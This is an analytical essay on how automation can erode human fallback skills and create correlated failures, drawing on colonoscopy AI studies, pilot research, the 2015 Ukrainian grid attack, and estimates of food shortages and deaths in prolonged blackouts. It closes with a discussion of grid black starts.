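Automation can make a system more reliable but also more dangerous. In an invented example, a waterworks has ten failures a year before automation. Its staff are used to them, and the fallback fails only 1% of the time. After automation there is one failure a year, but the staff are out of practice and the fallback fails 20% of the time. Severe failures, in which the fallback fails too, therefore rise from an average of one every ten years to one every five.

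| Situation | Failures a year | Chance that the fallback fails | Severe failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Automated, staff out of practice | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Automated, break-even | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Automated, staff in practice | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

With out-of-practice staff, the town has a severe failure every five years on average instead of every ten. Automation has cut failures to a tenth, so the fallback can become ten times less reliable, failing 10% of the time, before severe failures increase. If regular practice keeps that rate at 5%, automation halves the number of severe failures and prevents nine minor ones a year.

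The break-even point is lower if severe failures also last longer. For example, if out-of-practice staff take three times as long to restore the water, the town is worse off once the fallback fails more than about 3% of the time.

The managers would find it hard to tell which case they were in. Even at 0.2 severe failures a year, the waterworks would have a 55% chance of having none in the first three years. They would see 90% fewer failures and probably conclude that it had become safer.

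### Doctors with and without AI

The most discussed evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they introduced a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average.

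The fall was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but the tool may not have caused it. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may look less carefully when they are busier, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

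Even on days with the tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the tool arrived. That difference could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either their skill had fallen by more than the tool could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. This time the measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

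The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, then fell to 36.3%. Once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, the last figure did not differ significantly from the first.

This is better evidence than the Polish study, because the researchers planned it in advance and it covered more examinations by each doctor. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so skills could have changed over time for other reasons. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The tool also never improved their results, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little chance to become dependent on it.

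The timing of the tests may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might wear off once the tool is gone. Even temporary deskilling would weaken the fallback, because operators whose automation has just failed have no time to readjust.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved anyway over such a long period. Sánchez concludes that the existing studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

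### Pilots who fly by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument when the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, and the average deviation in those five was 4,686 feet.

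Lack of practice may explain part of the difference. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, but none practised navigating by radio beacons alone. However, most coped without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, even though only two ever practised without it. Casner and colleagues think well-learned hand skills resist forgetting, which is consistent with a 1971 study of pilots who had not flown for four months. Casner's team did not test the same pilots before and after years of automation, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

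Manual skills seem to suffer without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots use a lot of automation, but they also make few flights a month, so automation may not be the only reason they lack practice.

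Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that, in an analysis at one large airline, 30% of pilots moved the rudder back and forth too much after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This resembles the overcorrection Bainbridge described. The article also says that pilots avoid practising manual flying on real flights because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's flight-monitoring system.

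If other trades resemble aviation, engineers at a failed waterworks could probably still turn the valves but might not know which ones to turn. That would be a serious weakness in an unusual breakdown, when staff first have to work out what has gone wrong.

### Fifteen minutes of fractions

Randomised experiments give better evidence that AI help causes a loss of performance, though their tasks have so far been simple. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for a group that never had the assistant.

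That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped some weak participants stay in. They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. Among the 585 people in the final sample, the AI group solved 71% of the last problems and the others solved 77%. Participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

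Liu and colleagues measured the effect of missed practice and lower persistence in a 15-minute fractions task, not the decay of a mastered skill. Their study therefore cannot show what happens to an engineer's skills over ten years.

Results that people achieve with AI could also mislead managers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people scored higher with AI than they did afterwards without it. A company that records only its staff's assisted work could therefore overestimate how good a fallback they are.

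### Lost staff, tools and paper

Falling back to manual operation takes staff, equipment and records as well as skill. An engineer who remembers perfectly how to run a water treatment plant by hand still can't do it if the company has cut the night shift from six people to one, replaced the handwheels on the valves with electric motors, and stored its only map of the pipes on a server that is down. Retraining her would not solve any of these problems.

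Paper records can disappear too. Manheim gives the example of a dairy farm that now depends on distant servers but would once have managed its supplies and orders on paper.

Skills fade gradually, and practice can restore them. Staff and equipment can take much longer to replace, and they are often lost all at once through a management decision, as the respirators are in "The Machine Stops". Manheim cites Danzig's argument that competition will inevitably keep removing people from the operation of automated systems.

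In March 2019, ransomware, which locks computers so that attackers can demand payment, disabled much of the network of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. The company refused to pay and kept producing metal, with many of its plants using manual controls and paper. According to a BBC report by Joe Tidy, some long-retired workers came back to help colleagues run things the old way. The attack cost the company at least £45 million. Norsk Hydro had relied partly on the skills of people who no longer worked there, and a company that automates now may not be able to call on such people in 20 years.

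### One flaw in ten places

A fallback also depends on help from elsewhere, and monoculture can remove that help. Suppose ten essential services each fail on 1% of days, independently. All ten would fail on the same day once in 10²⁰ days on average, far longer than the age of the universe. Three or more would fail together about once in 24 years.

If the ten services shared a component that failed on one day in 1,000 and stopped them all, they would fail together about once every three years. Each service would still work on almost 99% of days, so its managers would hardly notice the difference.

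CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 had this effect on many organisations at once. Simultaneous failures are also harder to repair. Ten waterworks that all have to run by hand at the same time cannot lend one another experienced staff, and each company may have counted on the same few experts in its emergency plan.

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing breaks. In "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own human judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they rank the candidates identically, so the firm that chooses second gets the second name on the list. With separate judgements, the second firm often finds its own favourite still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in some cases each firm does best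 by choosing the algorithm, even though the two would together hire better people if neither used it.

The model is about the quality of hiring and does not include outages. It is relevant here because it shows that firms making individually sensible choices can end up in a monoculture, even when this leaves them worse off as a group.

Buying AI from different suppliers may provide less variety than it seems. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on test questions. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This supports one part of Christiano's worry about correlated automation failure, although answering test questions is very different from controlling a power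 grid.

Businesses also share cloud computing suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had roughly 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. On 18 November that year, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the internet's websites. ChatGPT, X and many other otherwise unrelated services became unreachable for several hours.

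### When sharing is safer

A single well-maintained system may still be safer than many poor ones. Suppose ten towns each run their own water software, and each loses its supply for three days a year. They then move to one software supplier with a full-time security team, whose system fails in all ten towns at once for half a day a year. Residents now spend a sixth as long without water.

Whether the shared system makes the towns safer overall depends on how much worse it is for them all to lose water at once. Suppose each day that one town is without water counts as one unit of harm. If harm adds up, ten separate systems that each fail for three days a year cause 30 units, and a shared system that fails for half a day causes 5. But towns that still have water can send tankers to those that don't, so simultaneous failures may do disproportionate harm. If the daily harm rises with the square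 of the number of towns affected, the separate systems cause about 30 units a year, because they rarely fail on the same day. The shared system causes 50, because its half-day failure does harm at a rate of 100 units a day.

Sharing therefore suits a service that others can temporarily replace, or that people can do without for a while. It is riskier for water and power, especially if the shared system also controls the fallback. The towns could keep most of the benefit by using the common software every day while making sure each town can still run its pumps without it.

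Ukraine benefited from using shared cloud systems in 2022. Shortly before the Russian invasion, its parliament changed the law so that government agencies could move their data to commercial cloud systems abroad. Microsoft's 2022 report "Defending Ukraine" describes an early missile strike on a government data centre. Agencies that had copied their data abroad could keep working, and few of them could have built a network of foreign data centres on their own.

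### Ukraine's grid in 2015

Ukraine also provides one of the best examples of a manual fallback that worked. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies. According to Kim Zetter's 2016 account in *Wired*, an operator at one of them watched his cursor move across the screen by itself and click the controls that disconnect substations. He tried to regain control, but the attackers logged him out and changed his password.

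The attackers disconnected at least 30 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. They also tried to prevent a quick repair:

- They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not reconnect them remotely.
- They switched off backup power in two of the control centres.
- They wiped computers.
- They flooded a call centre with calls, so customers could not report that they had no electricity.

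Together these steps disabled the automation and much of what the companies would have used to repair it. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and power returned everywhere within one to six hours.

The crews could do this because the breakers had local controls that did not depend on the damaged devices. The crews also had vehicles and fuel, and knew how to reconnect each substation safely. Zetter reports that experts thought many US grid companies would have had more trouble, because their control systems lacked a manual backup. Although the older Ukrainian equipment was too easy to break into, crews could operate it more easily without a computer.

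This success is limited evidence about a collapse. The attackers opened switches but did not destroy transformers. The national grid still had electricity, so it did not need a black start, and the crews had to work in only part of the country. In a nationwide attack, each crew would have had many more substations to visit.

### What it costs to keep a manual mode

The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours, but more than two months later their control centres were still not fully working, and staff continued to operate breakers by hand.

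Manual operation on that scale takes a lot of people. A company that had to keep two people at each of 30 substations around the clock would need 10,080 working hours a week, or about 250 full-time staff, to replace a control room that might employ 20. Crews who drive between several substations would reduce the number but respond more slowly. A company can borrow people from other jobs for a day or two, but few could keep 250 in reserve for months, so manual operation is mostly a way to gain time for repairs.

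Practice costs money too, and it can be risky. The automated waterworks in the earlier example has one failure a year and a fallback that fails 20% of the time, so it has 0.2 severe failures a year. If monthly drills reduce the fallback's failure rate to 5%, severe failures from ordinary faults fall to 0.05 a year. But if the staff practise on the live system and each drill has a 0.5% chance of causing a severe failure, the drills add 0.06 a year. The total is 0.11, which is well below 0.2 but slightly above the rate before automation.

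A simulator would avoid the added risk. Bainbridge notes that a simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic and therefore expensive one. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, however. She recommends using simulators to teach general strategies for solving problems, and having operators control the real process by hand for a short period in each shift where possible.

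Managers can also use drills to measure how reliable the fallback is, which they can't learn quickly from real failures. If the automation fails once a year, a fallback that fails 20% of the time still has an 11% chance of working ten times in a row, so ten years without a fallback failure would not rule out dangerous neglect. Monthly drills provide 12 tests a year, though a drill that everyone expects is easier than a real emergency at night.

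Some failures happen too fast for any manual fallback to work. Bainbridge says that a process that can go wrong within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

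## From lost services to mass death

When a service and its fallback have both failed, people live on what is already stored in batteries, tanks, warehouses and kitchens. These stocks run out at very different speeds.

*What happens during a blackout*, a report for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what would run out and when. It first appeared in German in 2011, and Florian Jehn, who studies global catastrophes and food, summarises it in *The consequences of large scale blackouts*. Petermann and colleagues interviewed experts and reasoned through each sector but had no budget for modelling, so the times below are informed estimates for Germany.

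| Time without power | What stops or runs out |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Electric trains, traffic lights, most water pumps |
| Hours | Landlines, mobile networks, card payments; animals in factory farms begin to die |
| About a day | Most private car journeys |
| A few days | Frozen food, shop stocks, most bank branches, pharmacies and doctors' surgeries |
| About a week | Nearly all medical care |

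### The first week

Communications fail early, which makes every later shortage harder to manage. Mobile phones still have charge, but the base stations lose power just as everyone tries to call. Radio stations with emergency power keep working longest. Germany has large food reserves, but staff in shops with empty shelves can't tell the warehouse what they need, and warehouse staff can't reach their drivers.

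Fuel supply also depends on electricity, because even a filling station with full tanks needs power to run its pumps. A hospital with three days of diesel for its generator needs a delivery by the third day, which requires a depot with its own power, a tanker lorry and a driver who can get to work.

The banks' central computers have good backup power and keep running, so automatic payments continue to leave the accounts of businesses that can no longer take money from customers. Some firms run short of cash by the end of the first week.

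Water is the first shortage that threatens healthy people, who can live for weeks without food but only a few days without drinking. Some water remains in the pipes, and gravity still supplies low-lying districts. Sewers may start to block after some weeks because too little water flows through them, and treatment works may have to release raw sewage into rivers that people now want to drink from. Cooking over open flames also makes house fires more likely, and firefighters have less water to put them out.

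Germany has an unusually good backup water supply. During the Cold War it built a separate network of emergency wells. The network now has about 5,200 wells and could supply an average of 15 litres per person a day, roughly a tenth of normal use but enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing.

People who were already ill would probably die first. Home ventilators run down within hours, and dialysis patients can survive only days without treatment. A heatwave or cold spell can worsen the effects of an outage, according to UNDRR's *Power Outage/ or Blackout*.

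### Duration and area

Ivanov (2022) simulated supply chains and found that the main influences on a blackout's impact might include how long it lasted, how it spread between regions, whether supplies and transport failed together, and how irrationally customers behaved. The list does not include the blackout's cause. Losing power affects a freezer in the same way whether the cause is a cyberattack or a fallen tree.

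The size of the affected area matters so much because a whole country is harder to supply from outside than a town. At 15 litres per person a day, a town of 100,000 people needs 1,500 tonnes of water daily, or 60 loads in 25-tonne tankers. Neighbouring towns could probably deliver that. A country of 80 million without wells would need 48,000 loads a day, and its neighbours might have no power either.

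The trigger still matters because it determines what breaks, and replacing a transformer takes far longer than closing a switch. The trigger can also damage the backups. Petermann and colleagues expect airports to run for days or even weeks on emergency generators, but Jehn notes that this would not hold after a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

An outage does not have to last months to disrupt food supplies. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes a 2008 ice storm in southern China that brought down power systems and halted railways. Food became scarcer and more expensive in 11 provinces, although the rest of the country still had power.

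### Food after months without power

Jehn reports that Petermann and colleagues thought it mostly impossible to predict beyond the first week. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) tried to go further. Its model follows five systems over time (the electricity grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce) and calculates how the state of each affects the food supply.

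They considered two attacks on the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid and recovery takes a few weeks or months. Food consumption falls a good deal, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared food equitably. In the second, an electromagnetic pulse hits most of the mainland and recovery takes a year, which could bring famine. Jehn reports that calories fall below half their earlier level in the more pessimistic version of this case, which begins with the grid losing 60% of its capacity to supply power. He thinks the total blackout that Petermann and colleagues describe would be at least as bad and might cause society to collapse.

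The team checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and found a good match. But the main blackout lasted about a week, too short for a country to miss a harvest or use up its spare parts, so the check supports the model's predictions for the first weeks much more than those for the twelfth month.

"Equitably" is also a large assumption. An average of 2,100 calories a day per person can keep everyone alive if the food is shared equally, but if half the population gets 2,800, the other half gets 1,400 and slowly starves.

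### Farming without industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electricity and industry. They studied wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres wide and compared the yields in each square with the climate, the soil and the use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then reduced the inputs to what farmers might have after the catastrophe and calculated new yields.

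In the first year, tractors can keep working on stored fuel. The world holds diesel equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil above ground, and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser and pesticides fall to roughly a tenth of normal, and electric irrigation pumps stop. From the second year there is no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide. Farmers plough with cattle, one for every five hectares, and their only fertiliser is the manure from those animals.

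| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The regions that use the most inputs lose the most. Yields fall by about 48% in North America in the later years and by up to 75% in parts of central Europe, but by only about 26% in Africa.

The true losses would probably be larger, as Moersdorf and colleagues say. They had no usable worldwide data on seeds, for example, and most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed each year because seed saved from hybrids performs badly. An earlier study put the fall at 60%.

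The diesel estimate also looks optimistic. It assumes farms would get all the diesel they need and essential transport would run on petrol, but most heavy lorries and many emergency generators need diesel too. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which casts some doubt on the statistics. The team suspects poor or badly aligned data.

Another problem is that the model uses the yields of farms that have no machines today to predict how mechanised farms would do without theirs. Farmers who work without machines already have ploughs, trained animals and suitable seeds, and they know how to work by hand. A Kansas farmer who lost his tractor would have none of these advantages. Here reliance on machines clearly makes the scenario worse, through the same loss of skill and equipment that makes it harder to run a waterworks by hand.

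A farmer might also be unable to plant all his land. The model estimates yield per hectare, so it doesn't count this loss. If yields halve and a third of the fields lie empty, the harvest falls by two-thirds.

The two food models are not fully independent. Morgan Rivers and David Denkenberger worked on both models and belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which advocates preparing for such catastrophes.

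### From smaller harvests to deaths

Moersdorf and colleagues do not convert their yields into deaths. Applying the same percentage to the population would not give a reliable death toll, because how much people eat also depends on what happens to food after the harvest.

Farmers feed much of their corn and soya to animals. Suppose a country's fields produce 100 units of calories. People eat 50 directly, animals eat 40 and return 5 as meat and milk, and 10 go to waste, so people get 55 units in total. If the harvest halves but the country slaughters most of its animals and stops the waste, people can still get close to 50 units, a fall of about a tenth.

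People can also survive for a long time on little food. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, 36 healthy young men lived for 24 weeks on about half their usual calories. They lost around a quarter of their weight and became weak and depressed, but none died. But they had clean water, heating and doctors. Hungry people without these would often die of infections before they starved.

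The death toll could be higher than an estimate based on crop yields alone. Global food reserves typically last four to seven months, so people could starve before a good harvest arrives. Food also has to cross borders, since even a country with good harvests may depend on imported grain. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one export ban can set off others, as each government fears that it won't be able to buy food later. ALLFED's *catastrophic risks to food* states that losing agriculture in a single region would raise costs and limit access to food everywhere.

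A global loss of industry could therefore cause famine even where enough food exists. The death toll could be in the millions or the billions, depending heavily on how well transport and government still worked. The yield model assumes that both still work to some extent.

### Puerto Rico, 2017

Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria, the longest in modern American history, gives some idea of how deaths build up even when help arrives. The hurricane struck on 20 September 2017 and cut power to almost all of the island's roughly 3.3 million people. A month later about four in five customers still had no power, and crews did not reconnect the last neighbourhoods until August 2018.

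For almost a year, the official death toll stood at 64. It included only deaths that officials had formally linked to the storm, and a doctor may write "diabetes" on a death certificate even if the patient's insulin spoiled in a warm refrigerator. Researchers therefore estimated excess deaths, the number of deaths above that expected in a normal year.

A 2018 George Washington University study, commissioned by the government of Puerto Rico, estimated 2,975 excess deaths from Hurricane Maria by the end of February 2018. It used death records and allowed for people who had left the island, and the government adopted its figure. Earlier that year, Nishant Kishore and colleagues had published a survey of 3,299 households in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They estimated 4,645 deaths by the end of December 2017, but with a margin of error from 793 to 8,498, because the households had reported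 only 38 deaths. On average, the households had gone 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. They blamed about a third of the deaths they reported on delayed or interrupted medical care.

The estimate based on death records is more reliable. It is 46 times the original count, but only about 0.09% of the population. Wind, floods and landslides caused some of those deaths, so the loss of services killed an even smaller share of the population.

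Puerto Rico therefore shows that a region can go without most of its electricity for months and keep nearly everyone alive, but it had a great deal of help. Ships and aircraft brought food, water, generators, fuel and repair crews from the US mainland. Many people also left, and the population fell by about 130,000, nearly 4%, in the year to July 2018. In a global failure, no outside region could send supplies or take people in. Relief was slow and many Puerto Ricans criticised it severely, but we can infer little from the island's experience about how many people would have died without it.

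### Texas, 2021

Texas had a much shorter blackout, in much colder weather. From 15 February 2021, grid operators disconnected millions of people to keep the whole system from collapsing, and some had no power for up to four days. Power stations had failed in the cold or run out of gas. Some gas facilities had frozen, and others couldn't supply the power stations because they had lost electricity themselves.

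The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, 161 of them to exposure to cold and 19 to carbon monoxide. Reporters at BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Both counts include some people who would have died even if the power had stayed on, such as those killed in crashes on icy roads.

In Texas, a few days without heating killed hundreds of people who had plenty of food. In a northern city that lost power in January, mass deaths from cold could therefore begin before anyone starved. Texas also had help from the rest of the United States, which was still working and could send water, generators and plumbers.

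### The claim that 90% would die

Commentators on electromagnetic pulses often say that a year-long blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans. In 2015, Peter Vincent Pry, a former EMP Commission staff member, told Congress that a pulse from a nuclear weapon or the Sun could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans". In *The EMP Threat*, Pry (2015) attributed the deaths to starvation, disease and social collapse.

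The 90% figure entered the congressional record through a novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*. Representative Roscoe Bartlett, who had read the book before publication, described it at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, transcribed in *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). In the story, a missile bursts over Nebraska and shuts down the country's infrastructure. A year later, 90% of Americans are dead, and only 25,000 people remain alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and William Graham, the commission's chairman, replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

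Graham admitted that no country of 300 million people had ever lost its infrastructure. He supported the figure by arguing that Americans once grew their own food and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, which fits. But it had about 76 million in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity or a tractor. By the same reasoning, a quarter of the population would survive, two and a half times as many people as the 1860 figure implies. Americans in 1900 did have about 20 million horses and mules and knew how to farm with them, so their descendants might do worse. The comparison can support quite different answers depending on the year chosen.

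It is also an estimate of how many people a rural economy can feed indefinitely, not how many would die in the first year, when people could eat stored grain and slaughtered livestock. And it assumes that nobody restores power in any important region and that no other country sends food. EPRI's damage estimate, which is milder than the commission's, is a reason to doubt the first assumption.

People on the commission did not always give the same figure. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes Lowell Wood, a physicist on the commission, as saying that its estimate for a blackout of over a year was tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", and then that most Americans would die. "Nine out of ten" was already a headline when, as Power Magazine's *Expert* reports, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that the commission's 2008 report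 dealt with the matter briefly.

Real starvation has rarely killed people at close to that rate, even in terrible conditions. In the winter of 1941–42, during the German siege of Leningrad, the city had almost no electricity, heating or running water, and many people received 125 grams of poor bread a day. Historians commonly estimate that at least 800,000 civilians, about a third of the city's roughly 2.5 million, died during the siege. Some food did come in across a frozen lake, and hundreds of thousands of people got out.

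Tens of millions of people could plausibly die if the whole United States had no power for a year and little outside help, since Blouin and colleagues find that famine is possible in a milder case. The estimate that 90% of the population would die depends on several further assumptions that its proponents have not justified.

### Whether people help or fight

In the novel, hungry gangs do some of the killing. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* repeats a milder suggestion that people would panic-buy petrol, bottled water and toilet paper after a grid failure. Such a rush could happen even if nobody panicked, because a shopper who expects empty shelves has good reason to buy early.

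Sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s have mostly found that people cooperate. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the field, reviews this work in "Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities" (2008) and concludes that panic is rare and that survivors, rather than officials, carry out most early rescues. Neighbours dig people out, share food and take in strangers. Looting happens, but much less often than people believe.

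Whether a blackout leads to disorder seems to depend on circumstances. New York lost power in 1965, 1977 and 2003. The first and third blackouts were largely peaceful, but in 1977 looters and arsonists damaged more than 1,600 shops in about a day. The city was then in a deep financial crisis, with high unemployment and a heatwave.

Quarantelli also studied an exception that resembles the collapse scenario more closely. After Hurricane Hugo hit the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, looting was widespread and some police officers joined in. The island was isolated, the destruction was severe, the authorities were ineffective and the population was already sharply divided between rich and poor. During Venezuela's long blackout in March 2019, looters attacked about 500 businesses in and around Maracaibo, according to a local business association.

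Most of this research covers days or weeks in which survivors could expect help. Studies of famine are a better guide to the months after that. The anthropologist Robert Dirks reviewed many of them in "Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine" (1980) and found that people are typically more generous at first, then share only with close relatives, and in the final stage even families may break up. There is therefore good reason to expect cooperation in the first week of a blackout, but that cooperation is poor evidence of how people would behave in the sixth month.

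A government that expects the early cooperation can give neighbourhoods water, radios and information while people are most willing to share them.

### Food that needs little industry

The most direct remedy is to keep the grid working. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that protecting the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, or about $60 per American, and that doing so worldwide would cost around $100 billion. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. The paper also recommends a backup plan, since governments may not pay and the protection may fail.

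Storing several years of food is a poor backup plan because it would be very expensive, take years to build up and raise food prices for people who are already hungry. Moving existing stocks may be cheaper. Petermann and colleagues found that Germany keeps its food and fuel reserves in a few large storage sites, so it could improve by spreading them out and paying some ordinary shops to keep more stock and a generator.

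The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) summarises a similar idea from a US presidential advisory council. Communities would equip existing buildings, such as schools and shopping centres, with enough fuel, power and communications to shelter residents in an emergency. Small local grids could power these buildings, and solar panels make such grids easier to build. However, many rooftop solar systems switch off when the main grid fails unless the owner has installed equipment that lets them run alone.

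Some proposals for feeding people without farms would help little here because they need the industry that has failed. For example, microbes that live on natural gas can produce edible protein, but *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) calculates that feeding one person this way would take about 6% of current US electricity production per person. If the grid could deliver only a tenth of its normal output, feeding the whole population would use about 60% of what was left. The factories would also need spare parts that people might no longer be able to make.

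Simpler methods are better suited to a world without power. Moersdorf and colleagues mention extracting nutrients from leaves. People can crush edible leaves, squeeze out the juice with a press and heat it over a fire until the protein forms a curd. They would need to know which leaves are safe, and nobody has shown that this method could feed a city.

Farms that depend less on fertiliser and pesticides would also lose less in the catastrophe, but converting farms in advance has drawbacks. Organic farming may need more land to produce the same amount of food, and small farms can be more vulnerable to local disasters. Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year as the best chance to adapt, because tractors would still be running. Communities would have to use that year to build wagons and hand tools, save seed, train oxen and learn crop rotations from farmers who still practise them. A region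 with written instructions and a few trained teachers could start in the first month.

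## Restarting services and rebuilding industry

People would have to live on stored food and simpler farming until engineers could restore the power. That may take only days if most of the equipment is intact, or years if much of it is ruined. If the factories that make replacement parts have stopped everywhere, the survivors would have to rebuild an industrial economy, which might take centuries.

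### Starting a grid from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity before they can produce any. A coal-fired station, for example, has to run its pumps, fans and fuel mills first. A black start therefore begins with the few stations that can start alone:

1. A station starts from its own battery or diesel generator. Hydroelectric stations suit this well, because they need little more than enough power to open a water gate. NESO, Britain's grid operator, calls such a source an anchor.
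2. Engineers connect it to a short stretch of dead power line. They avoid long stretches because a line that serves no customers pushes the voltage up.
3. The line carries power to a larger station, which uses it to run its pumps and starts generating.
4. Operators connect customers one block at a time and raise generation to match.
5. They join the resulting island to others that crews have started elsewhere.

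A mistake at any step can black out the island again. A district that normally uses 5 megawatts may draw 10 when its power returns, because every refrigerator and heater starts at once. If the island's generators can take on only 7 megawatts at a time, the frequency drops, protective equipment disconnects the generators, and the crew has to start again.

Batteries can help restart a grid. In British trials, they could pick up a block of demand more than five times larger than conventional generators of the same capacity could, according to ISON's *System restoration and black start technical session November 2024* (2025). But batteries run down, so conventional generators are still the preferred anchors for larger islands, the sections of grid that run separately during a restart.

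Joining two islands is delicate because their alternating currents must rise and fall in step. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists problems from past restorations. After the 2003 blackout in Italy, operators struggled to connect two weak islands that were too far out of step. They had also lost telecommunications and control data, so they could not see the state of the network. During the 2016 restoration in Australia, protective equipment reacted to the brief surge of current that a transformer draws when it is switched on.

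### What has to start first

Advice published by Australia's energy rule-maker, AEMC (2025), lists adequate communications among the minimum requirements for a stable electrical island. But telephone exchanges need the electricity that operators are trying to restore. A similar problem arises where gas-fired power stations depend on electric compressors to push gas through the pipes.

Engineers break such loops with stored energy, so they must complete the restart before it runs out. Substations, for instance, use batteries to work their switches and protective relays, and many of these batteries last less than a day. A failed first attempt uses up some of that time. Once the batteries are flat, crews have to visit each substation, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

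Operators can reduce the danger by reconnecting telephone exchanges and gas compressors before homes. They can also avoid the public telephone network by using private lines and satellite phones, as CIGRE Australia's *System restoration procedures and practices* recommends. These precautions cost little compared with the damage from a long blackout. A restart can still succeed despite the loops, but a utility's plan may work only if several other organisations have kept their own reserves.

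### Software that nobody trusts

Engineers can usually restart with the software they had before an accident, but after a cyberattack they may not know which computers still contain the attacker's code. CIGRE says restoration plans increasingly have to allow for cyberattacks because the grid and its information technology are so closely linked.

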